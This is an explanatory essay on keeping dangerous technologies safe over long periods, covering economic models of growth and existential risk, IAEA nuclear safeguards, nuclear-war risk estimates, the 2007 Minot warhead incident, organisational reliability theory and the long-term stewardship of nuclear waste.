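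In the model, faster growth improves the chance of survival because growth motivates safety. A sudden ten-year leap forward in 2024 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This result holds only if policy responds to technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for a 2025 conference, safety policy instead follows a fixed timetable that multiplies the hazard by $(1+t)^{-2}$, however advanced technology has become. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the hazards have a finite sum and survival is possible. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the policy gets stricter every year.

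### Stopping instead of spending more

The Stanford economist Charles Jones described a different danger in *Life and Growth* (2016). In his "Russian roulette" model, each advance in technology is like pulling a trigger. All the risk is transition risk, so a society that stops developing new technology is perfectly safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, with no separate safety policy, the hazard is

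$$\delta = \bar\delta\,\frac{\dot A}{A},$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances. Ten years of 2% growth carry the same total risk as five years of 4% growth.

For a planner with $\gamma$ above 1, it is best to stop at the technology level

$$\hat A = \left(\frac{\bar\delta+\gamma-1}{\bar\delta}\right)^{1/(\gamma-1)}.$$

Suppose $\bar\delta$ is 0.1, so that each doubling of technology carries about a 7% risk of catastrophe, and $\gamma$ is 1.5. The formula then gives a stopping point of 36. In the simulation $A$ was about 9 in 2024, so this society would accept two more doublings, with a combined risk of about 13%, and then stop for good. The discount rate does not appear in the formula because an impatient planner discounts the benefits of the next advance and the loss from a catastrophe by the same factor.

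After that, the society no longer needs any vigilance, because it has given up further growth in exchange for safety. The model leaves out enforcement, though in practice somebody would have to make sure that no laboratory resumed the work. Jones has since applied the same approach to AI. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, he concludes that most people should be very cautious about accepting extinction risk for economic gain, unless AI could also help people live longer.

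Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the case for stopping completely depends on risk being exactly proportional to speed. If advances are more dangerous when they happen at the same time, progress that is slow enough carries almost no risk per advance, which makes slow growth better than none. Very fast growth is better than none if advances are less dangerous when they happen together.

Safety policy changes the comparison again, because one safeguard may cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a city at once, so it costs no more when the laboratories all work in the same year. But protective equipment must be bought for each laboratory, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula does not fit such cases. The formula would not fit the monthly inspections either.

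The newest versions of the paper give transition risk more weight. In December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that accelerating technology typically lowers long-term risk, unless policy fails in an extreme way or speed itself adds directly to risk. Their December 2025 abstract instead describes a rate of technological growth that minimises risk, which "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, they see no conflict between consumption and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), the best rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, because faster growth then adds transition risk even as it shortens the time spent in dangerous states. Gan cites a further version from January 2026.

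The 2024 model does not support 2PM's conclusion that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. In that model, the hazard keeps rising forever if the economy grows but the share spent on safety does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth helps largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

### Whether the hazard will fall at all

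The falling half of the curve would support what philosophers call the **time of perils** hypothesis, which says that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period and that the risk will become very low if we survive it. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Ord holds a version of it. If the hypothesis is false and the risk stays high, preventing a catastrophe this century does much less good, because a later one will probably happen anyway.

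According to *Summary*, a digest of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, but he does not accept it. He criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which the hazard depends on how much people consume, so a society can always reduce its risk by producing less and protecting itself more. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. For example, consuming less does not make a recipe for a pathogen less dangerous.

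Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 model withstands this criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly, and the sacrifice can consist of banning and monitoring dangerous uses. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but his doubt still applies to the assumption that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, which guarantees that a society can lower the hazard without growing poorer, however advanced its technology becomes. The assumption may hold for reactors, which are large and easy to find. It is harder to defend for a technology that eventually lets one person with cheap equipment cause the catastrophe, because the number of people to watch could then grow faster than the means of watching them.

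The earlier model, which Aschenbrenner first circulated in 2019, also differs in that protection can accumulate. Its researchers work on either consumption technology or safety technology, and their discoveries last. Even so, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if a larger economy greatly increases the danger and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

Ben Snodin critiques this model in a three-part review on the EA Forum, which ends with *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*. He objects that its hazard formula reduces everything that affects existential risk to total consumption, total safety production and a few constants, so humanity's prospects depend on two exponents for which there is very little evidence. The 2024 version has a simpler formula but the same problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond in an appendix by proving their main results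 for a much wider class of formulas. The results therefore depend less on one particular formula, but the class still excludes cases in which technology raises the hazard faster than sacrifice can lower it.

### Many governments instead of one planner

The model has a single planner who weighs everyone's losses. Real governments bear the full sacrifice of their own safety measures but share the benefits with the rest of the world. Suppose ten equal countries each control a tenth of the danger and count only their own citizens' losses. Each then acts as if the future were worth a tenth as much. With the paper's values, the hazard late on the path still falls by 0.4% a year, but it is about 6.3 times as high as under a single planner. A cumulative risk of 0.25 would rise to about 1.6, reducing the chance of surviving forever from 78% to 21%.

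Rivalry could do more damage than this kind of free-riding. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that announced the 2019 draft, points out that states may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are. The planner turns to safety because extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but an advantage over an enemy does not lose value in the same way, since the enemy is getting richer too. If such competition drives the danger, growth will not necessarily reduce the hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes a similar reservation, accepting the Kuznets curve unless something like a lack of coordination prevents it.

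Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can shrink or reverse the benefits of growth, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the effect of wealth. They call for research on what distorts policy. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments already do far too little about existential risk, even by the standards of voters who care mainly about the near future, and a failure of that kind may well be lasting.

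### When danger makes people less patient

Even a perfectly coordinated society might respond weakly to a greater danger. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the risk of extinction makes people give less weight to the future. Parents can partly or fully make up for their own mortality by having children, who will enjoy what they leave behind, but this doesn't make up for extinction, which would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner therefore conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

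Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model already includes this effect, because $v$ counts future well-being only if civilisation survives to enjoy it. If well-being stays at $u$, the discount rate is $\rho$ and the hazard stays at $h$, then

$$v = \frac{u}{\rho+h}.$$

With $\rho$ at 2%, a hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the value of the future by about 5%, while a hazard of 2% a year halves it.

Whether this weakens the incentive depends on how safety effort reduces the hazard. A program that removes a fixed amount, say 0.01 percentage points a year, is worth almost half as much when the hazard is 2% as when it is 0.1%. But a program that removes a tenth of the existing hazard is worth about ten times as much at 2%, because it removes much more hazard. Safety effort in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model removes a proportion of the hazard, so their planner gives up more for safety when the danger is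 greater.

The paradox is more serious for work whose benefits arrive late. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the planner values a benefit that arrives in 50 years at 35% of the same benefit today, compared with 14% when the hazard is 2% a year. A frightened society might therefore hire more inspectors immediately and neglect the research and institutions that Ord relies on to keep later centuries safe with constant effort.

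## Nuclear weapons: a demand that looks constant and attention that lapses

Inspectors are more useful against nuclear weapons than against most other technological dangers, because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. A country gets the uranium from an enrichment plant, and the plutonium by running a reactor and chemically separating it from the used fuel. Neither material multiplies the way a pathogen does, so a stock that inspectors have weighed and sealed should weigh the same a year later. Counting would not help if anyone could make a bomb from ordinary materials, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

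Much the same work recurs every year, and nearly all of it is vigilance. Operators account for their nuclear material, and inspectors check their records. In countries with warheads, soldiers guard them and track who has custody of each one, while crews at warning centres decide whether a signal on a screen shows a missile.

### What the inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures this material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

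Inspectors account for nuclear material by taking the opening stock, adding what arrived, subtracting what left and comparing the result with what is there. This works well for sealed fuel rods, which they can count, but less well in plants that handle powders and liquids. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its books can be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and samples.

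The amount and type of nuclear material determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is one month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this in July 2025, after the June military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, and said that verification of Iran's stock was overdue. In November the one-month goal was unchanged, but no one could apply it, and the IAEA was still waiting for Iran's report on the affected facilities and their material.

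### More material for the same money

The stock of nuclear material that inspectors have to watch keeps growing. According to an IAEA brochure, it grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018, and the agency's budget did not keep pace. By 2022 the agency was applying safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. In 2024 the IAEA reported that both the amount of material and the number of facilities were still increasing.

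Some of this growth would happen even if nobody built another reactor. A reactor running at constant power produces plutonium every year, and the main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Where the used fuel stays in storage, each year's output adds to the amount being monitored.

Since the 1980s, member countries have usually let the IAEA's regular budget rise only with inflation, a policy called zero real growth. In 1998 GAO urged the US State Department to reconsider its support for the policy. The government reconsidered and decided not to exempt the agency from its limits on budget growth. In *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2024–2025*, the director general again proposed zero real growth, and *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025* follows the same policy.

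Spending on safeguards fits this pattern. World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*, published during a dispute over the 2010 budget, put it at about €121 million a year. GAO's figure for 2022 is about $161 million, or roughly €153 million at that year's exchange rate. The increase of about a quarter is close to the rise in euro-area prices over the same years. If the two figures cover the same work, real spending stayed about level. Because there was a quarter more material to monitor, this left a fifth less money per kilogram.

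The agency has partly closed the gap by checking some material less often and monitoring remotely. Where it is satisfied that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can check spent fuel once a year instead of every three months. By 2022, cameras and detectors in 32 countries were sending it more than 1,790 streams of data. The agency still had to send inspectors, who spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

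It is hard to judge whether the hazard rose. Most of the added material is spent fuel, which is too radioactive to steal easily and needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. Better equipment may also have made up for the missing money. But moving a country from quarterly to yearly checks cuts costs only once, while the fuel keeps accumulating. GAO expects new reactor types to require costly new inspection methods. Enrichment has also become easier to hide, because centrifuge plants need far less space and electricity than the plants that enriched uranium in the 1940s.

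### Warheads without a treaty

Inspection of the largest arsenals lapsed. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each country could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts how the pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and how Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. They never resumed, so for almost six years the limits existed without the inspections meant to verify them.

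New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that the United States and Russia now have no mutual limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. It also mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* (Kang) reports that they promised dialogue but reached no concrete agreement. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two countries have over 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thinks China left without committing itself to three-way negotiations.

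Treaty inspections give each government a reason not to assume the worst about the other's arsenal, though they do not stop thieves or correct a faulty radar. Without inspections, each government has to rely on its own intelligence, and a wrong estimate matters most during a crisis.

### How likely is nuclear war in a year?

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of the steps that must all go wrong before a disaster happens. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, the sequence could start with a research rocket, a faulty computer chip or wild animals. Officers then assess the warning in stages before a leader decides whether to launch.

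Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose there are 100 ambiguous signals a year. One in 50 survives the first assessment, one in 50 of those reaches the president as a probable attack, and the president launches one time in 10. The hazard is then

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.4\%\ \text{a year}.$$

In a crisis, people at every stage may be more willing to believe that an attack is under way. If each of the three probabilities doubles, the hazard is eight times as high. Political tension is a source of common-cause failure because it weakens every stage of checking at once. Barrett and colleagues therefore use different data for calm and tense periods.

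Their median estimate is about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The range is wide because little information is public. For example, the counts of American warning conferences in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* cover only 1977 to 1983.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that one can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it. In an earlier article, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), he counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis. He assumed that a third of such events would grow into something like the Cuban missile crisis, that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in 10% to 50% of those crises, and that 10% to 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these numbers gives a 0.02%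 to 0.5% chance of full-scale war each year. Vice quotes a 10% risk of dying by nuclear weapons from Hellman's 2008 work, which corresponds to about 0.1% a year over a lifetime.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance within a century, if the hazard stays level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrett and colleagues, low end | 0.02% | 2% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 60% |
| Barrett and colleagues, high end | 7% | over 99.9% |
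| Hellman's 2008 article | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |

Neither estimate covers every route to nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and all other countries, and Hellman's calculation covers only one kind of crisis. The estimates also don't measure the risk of human extinction, since many people could survive a nuclear war.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far makes an annual risk of 7% hard to believe, but it barely helps anyone choose between 0.9% and 0.02%, which imply very different risks over a century. Barrett and colleagues assume that the current type of warning system dates from about 1975. The chance of getting through the half-century since then without an accidental war would have been under 3% at an annual risk of 7%, 64% at 0.9% and 99% at 0.02%. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have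 a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

Governments also might not want to minimize the hazard. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that deterrence works because any use of nuclear weapons might escalate into a full nuclear war. A government that relies on that threat deliberately keeps some of the danger, so better equipment and more careful officers can't eliminate the hazard.

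### Six warheads on the wrong aeroplane

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six live nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew it. The Defense Science Board advises the Pentagon, and its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan.

The Air Force was removing warheads from cruise missiles at Minot and flying the disarmed missiles to Barksdale. A bomber could carry 12, six on a rack called a pylon under each wing. Staff at Minot replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another that had some parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the daily work documents. The crews followed those outdated documents and took out a pylon whose missiles still had their warheads. Missiles look the same from the outside with or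 without a warhead.

Four groups should have caught the error.

| Who should have checked | What they did |
| --- | --- |
| The crew that opened the storage building | Failed to verify the missiles properly |
| The convoy crew | Connected the tow vehicle while the initial check was still under way, and skipped its own |
| The crew chief at the aircraft | Accepted the load without verifying it |
| The bomber's crew | Looked at only one pylon, the harmless one |

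The detail about the single pylon comes from *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The article adds that the weapons then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before the convoy crew finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

If each check missed a live warhead one time in 100, and the misses were independent, all four would miss it one time in 100 million. At Minot the misses were not independent, because everyone believed the missiles were inert and each group may have assumed that another had looked. The Defense Science Board also found that some other crews did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload required a physical check.

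The habits behind the mistake had developed gradually. The initial check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else began, but crews had started doing other work during it to save time. Minot had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and orange cones, but by 2007 it used one sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to confirm serial numbers and sign a form each time a bomber weapon changed hands, though it kept this requirement for the warheads of land-based missiles.

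Inspectors had missed the change too. A readiness inspection sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the board's inquiry, told the Senate that the inspections had narrowed until they no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

### Where the attention went

The United States had over 9,000 deployed strategic warheads in the late 1980s and planned to have at most 2,200 by 2012. The work of looking after them did not shrink in proportion, because each type of warhead needed its own procedures and experts, and the Air Force still had five types of strategic warhead in 2007, down from seven in 1990. But senior attention fell sharply. In 1990 a four-star general ran Strategic Air Command, whose main business was nuclear war, while in 2007 the most senior officers on the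 Air Force staff who dealt with nuclear weapons every day were colonels.

The Air Force had abolished Strategic Air Command in 1992 and divided its forces among three commands with other priorities. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. New crews did no nuclear training in the air. Most of the people handling the weapons had never served on nuclear alert, which ended for bombers in 1991. They had come to treat loading a warhead as an exercise.

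The board lists eight changes behind the decline and says that most had good reasons. The end of the Cold War and smaller arsenals probably made nuclear war less likely. Together, the changes left few people with the time or rank to notice that crews were cutting corners, although no single change ended the safeguards.

Peace alone doesn't explain the lapse. The Navy's nuclear organisation hardly changed after the Cold War, and the board found that the land-based missile force had also kept its focus. Their nuclear units had fewer competing duties than those where attention lapsed. The missile force still had problems, though. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management mentions that missile parts went to Taiwan by mistake in 2006.

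The Pentagon had also been warned. In 1995 an advisory committee wrote that the bomber units still had plenty of nuclear experience but would soon lose it unless somebody deliberately renewed it. Reports in 1998 and 2006 raised similar concerns. After the flight, the US Air Force (2008) interviewed 822 people for an internal review and made 36 observations, many of which had appeared in reports over the previous 15 years.

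The inquiries differed on how serious the problems were. The Air Force's review called the safety and security of its weapons "sound", though in need of strengthening, while the Task Force described a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline. The Task Force's judgement fits the evidence better, because four checks failed on a single shipment and the inspections meant to catch such failures had become too narrow. In June 2008 the Air Force's civilian head and its top general resigned. According to The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*, the service announced a new command for all its nuclear bombers and missiles that October.

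### Does success make people careful or careless?

Researchers had argued for years about whether any organisation can keep dangerous work safe for a long time. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested two answers against the history of American nuclear forces.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, developed high-reliability theory by studying why dangerous operations such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies failed so rarely. They credited backups for people and equipment, constant practice, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. On this view, years of success can strengthen vigilance because people build up skill and pass it on.

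The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and they are so tightly connected that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

Nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory. They had money, strict discipline and, by 1993, decades without an accidental war. Yet Sagan found many more close calls than he had expected. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

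That alarm was a safeguard, and so was a bomber that kept watch over the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, headquarters could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked very much like an attack.

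Sagan later described other ways safeguards can backfire. People may work less carefully when they know somebody else will check. One careful inspector who misses 5% of errors is better than two who trust each other and miss 30% each, because the pair will miss 9%. More guards also mean more chances of hiring a traitor. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with ten guards has a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with 100 has a 9.5% chance. The extra guards might still be worthwhile, but only if honest ones could stop a dishonest colleague.

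La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned the Berkeley group's observations into a promise of safety the group had never made. The group had described organisations that performed much better than anyone would expect, and had stressed how much continual work this took. La Porte also saw the two approaches as complementary. Near misses don't easily settle the matter, because the officer on the runway can count as evidence of luck or of a backup that worked.

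The same school has its own account of complacency. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people must keep making corrections so that nothing happens, but outsiders see only that nothing happened. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later wrote that reliable organisations treat small errors as warnings and distrust long quiet periods.

The Minot flight supports parts of both views. Looking closely at the missiles would have been enough to prevent it, without anyone having to foresee the kind of strange interaction between complex parts that Perrow's theory describes. The bomber force had also lost the leadership and practice that the Berkeley researchers consider essential, which is consistent with high-reliability theory. But this does not refute Sagan's more troubling point that safety competes with an organisation's other goals every year.

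Fewer accidents make this competition harder to win. With an accident rate of 1% a year, an officer who serves for 20 years has an 82% chance of never seeing an accident. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 98%. The safer the work becomes, the less people learn about its dangers from experience, and the more they depend on training. A force that kept its training budget level after 1991 would still have lost the daily practice that came with nuclear alert, so it would have needed extra training to stay as attentive.

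Adding inspections does not always help. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that a follow-up study by the Board, three and a half years after the flight, recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been involved in cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Commanders had come to expect perfect scores and used them in deciding promotions. The scores stayed high while officers shared the answers, so headquarters could not tell from them whether anyone's knowledge had slipped.

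## Nuclear power and its waste: Weinberg's demand for lasting institutions

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg warned that civilian nuclear power would need guardians like the officers who guard nuclear weapons, whom he compared to a priesthood, and perhaps for longer. Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and had helped invent the water-cooled reactor. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", published in *Science*, he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, since a breeder reactor makes more fuel than it consumes. In return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to.

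### What needed guarding, and for how long

Operators have to run reactors carefully for as long as society depends on them, which could be for ever if no other energy source as large is found. Somebody also has to keep the waste away from people, and Weinberg thought it would stay dangerous for about 200,000 years because it contains plutonium. He favoured burying it in salt, which would leave later generations little to do except remember where it was and stop anyone from drilling there.

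The US Atomic Energy Commission had chosen an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, for nuclear waste, but gave it up in the early 1970s. People had drilled for oil and gas in the area for decades, and nobody could be sure of finding and plugging all the holes.

Weinberg compared the commitment to the beginning of agriculture. Early farmers had to tend their fields every year and preserve their knowledge, because hunting could no longer feed so many people. Farming has lasted for thousands of years without any single institution to protect it. But people may not notice the effects of neglecting a waste site for centuries, whereas farmers who neglect a field go hungry within a year.

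Weinberg wanted a permanent body of experts to guard nuclear power and its waste. In the 1970s he also suggested the Catholic Church as a model, because no government had lasted even a thousand years.

### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Nuclear Energy*, an article from that summer, Weinberg admitted that he had been comfortable with the industry's record until then. An official study in 1975 had put the chance of a meltdown that released a few thousand curies of radioactivity at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. He now suspected that this estimate was too low, mainly because of human error. At Three Mile Island, two closed valves had disabled the backup water supply.

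Weinberg also worried about the growing number of reactors. If $N$ reactors each have a yearly accident probability $p$, the expected number of accidents a year is $Np$. If $p$ is 1 in 20,000, a hundred reactors would have one accident every 200 years on average, and 10,000 reactors would have one every two years. To keep accidents as rare as before, the larger industry would have to make each reactor a hundred times safer. The growing number of laboratories posed the same problem.

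Weinberg took some hope from air travel, which had become much safer per passenger mile as it expanded. But airlines had many crashes to learn from, and he did not think the public would put up with a nuclear accident every few years, even if nobody was hurt.

Weinberg proposed to confine reactors permanently to about 100 isolated sites, with as many as ten reactors at each. The sites and the land around them where the government would limit the population would commit 7,500 square miles to nuclear power permanently. Large sites would attract better staff and preserve knowledge of past mistakes, so a mishap at one reactor would be less likely to recur at its neighbour. At the time, 27 of the 41 American companies with nuclear plants had only one reactor. He also wanted operators to have the pay and status of an elite. The superintendent of a nuclear plant earned about $40,000 a year, compared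 with $100,000 for the pilot of a transatlantic jet, and the work was boring when the plant ran well.

Putting reactors together exposes them to common-cause failure, a drawback that his article does not discuss. In 2011, for example, a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

Weinberg kept the idea of the bargain but later looked for ways to ask less of society. In *Preface*, which introduces a collection in Weinberg's honour, his colleague Irving Spiewak describes a study they later worked on together, about inherently safe reactors that would depend less on alert operators. Weinberg still repeated his demand for vigilance and lasting institutions in *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel to his *Science* article.

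### A hazard that shrinks by itself

By 1979 Weinberg considered waste one of the lesser problems. Unlike a pathogen recipe, waste becomes less dangerous on its own. Each radioactive substance has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. If the half-life is $T$ years, the fraction left after $t$ years is $2^{-t/T}$.

| Time after the fuel leaves the reactor | Caesium-137 left (half-life 30 years) | Plutonium-239 left (24,000 years) | Iodine-129 left (16 million years) |
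| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 years | 0.1% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | practically none | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 years | none | 6% | 99.6% |

HuffPost Greece's *Φινλανδία* mentions the half-life of iodine-129 to show how long waste can remain dangerous. But a long half-life also means that few atoms decay each year. Iodine-129 produces about 1/500,000 as many decays per year as the same number of caesium-137 atoms.

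A common measure is the time until the waste is no more hazardous than the uranium ore it came from. Weinberg put this at about 1,000 years, while Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime* gives 100,000 years. Much of the difference comes from plutonium. Weinberg was describing the waste left after a plant extracts the uranium and plutonium for reuse, but Finland will bury whole fuel rods with the plutonium still inside. His figure also depends on how thoroughly the plant removes other long-lived heavy elements.

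Decay can make cumulative risk finite without any increase in effort. Suppose that a site has a yearly chance $h_0$ of a serious leak, and that the chance falls in step with the amount of radioactive material left. Over all time the cumulative risk is

$$\int_0^\infty h_0\,2^{-t/T}\,dt = \frac{h_0T}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44\,h_0T.$$

With $h_0$ at 1 in 100,000, this is about 0.0004 for a substance with a 30-year half-life and 0.35 for plutonium-239. The chance of never having a serious leak is then over 99.9% for the first and about 71% for plutonium.

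The formula leaves out container corrosion, which can raise the yearly chance of a leak for a while even though the contents are decaying. It also leaves out the new waste that reactors add as long as they keep running.

Radioactive decay also makes spent fuel easier to steal. Much of the radiation that protects recently spent fuel from thieves comes from caesium. After 300 years, nearly all the caesium has gone but 99% of the plutonium-239 remains, so some physicists describe an old repository as a plutonium mine. Vigilance against theft may therefore need to increase for several centuries, even though leaks require less of it over time.

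### Handing the waste from generation to generation

The world has produced almost 400,000 tons of spent fuel since the 1950s, and two-thirds of it is in temporary storage, according to IAEA figures in Newswav's *In Finland, the world's first facility to bury nuclear waste*. Most of the stored fuel is in pools of water or in heavy casks above ground. Staff have to guard it, keep the pools cool and eventually replace the casks.

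Supporters of **rolling stewardship** would organise such care so that it can continue indefinitely. The National Environmental Policy Institute's *Rolling Stewardship* (1999) accepts that people today cannot determine what later generations will do. But they can make sure the next generation knows about the contamination and has the tools to deal with it, and that generation can do the same for its successors. Gordon Edwards, a Canadian critic of nuclear power who prefers this approach to burial, has suggested a formal handover to new keepers about every 20 years. The waste stays within reach, so its keepers can repair a leaking container or use a better treatment if somebody invents one.

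Lasting institutions are vulnerable because they depend on many handovers. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 98.5% over 300 years, 61% over 10,000 years and 0.7% over 100,000 years. After a failure, someone might find the records and start again, but they might find the waste first.

Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, and Ann Keller examined what would make such a chain hold. In *Assuring institutional constancy* (La Porte and Keller, 1996), they use **institutional constancy** to mean that an organisation keeps honouring a commitment and achieving what it promised after the people who made the promise have gone. They argue that the public increasingly demands this of agencies that run hazardous systems.

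Some of their conditions concern political will. The organisation needs a formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement, and senior leaders who publicly insist on it. Its staff need habits and values that lead them to pass the commitment on to their successors. Regulators and citizens' groups have to keep pressing it from outside.

The other conditions concern ability. An organisation needs money, technical skill and a way to pass knowledge on to new staff and managers. It needs analysts who study how present decisions will affect later generations. It must also be able to notice early signs of failure and be certain it will have the means to repair the damage.

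The American bomber force had stopped meeting several of these conditions before the Minot flight. This suggests that they are sensible, but it also shows how quickly they can lapse. Almost all of them are forms of vigilance themselves, so somebody has to maintain them too.

### Planning for the guards to fail

The US Department of Energy has faced this problem at the sites where the government made nuclear weapons. Applegate and Dycus (1998), in *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes?*, examined the difficulty of looking after the department's contaminated land. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) reported that over 100 of the department's 144 waste sites would need long-term care, and it presented one of its findings under the heading "Institutional Controls Will Fail".

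Institutional controls include fences, guards, planning rules and warnings in property deeds. Such controls famously failed at Love Canal, a chemical waste dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In 1953 a chemical company sold the dump to the local school board for one dollar, with a warning in the deed. The board built a school there and developers built houses nearby. Twenty-five years after the sale, the state declared an emergency because chemicals were leaking into homes.

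The National Research Council recommended removing contamination where possible, isolating what remained, and relying on human oversight only as a last resort. Reasonably vigilant oversight might be possible for several decades, or a century or more, but it might not be acceptable for problems lasting thousands of years. The department should also leave sites so that later generations could clean them up again.

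Several of the Council's suggestions would make neglect less likely. A trust fund could protect the work from budget cuts, and rewards could encourage citizens to report lapses. The Council did not want to rely on citizens' groups, though, because they too suffer from "atrophy of vigilance". It preferred sites that people can see, such as nuclear historic parks, to ones they might forget.

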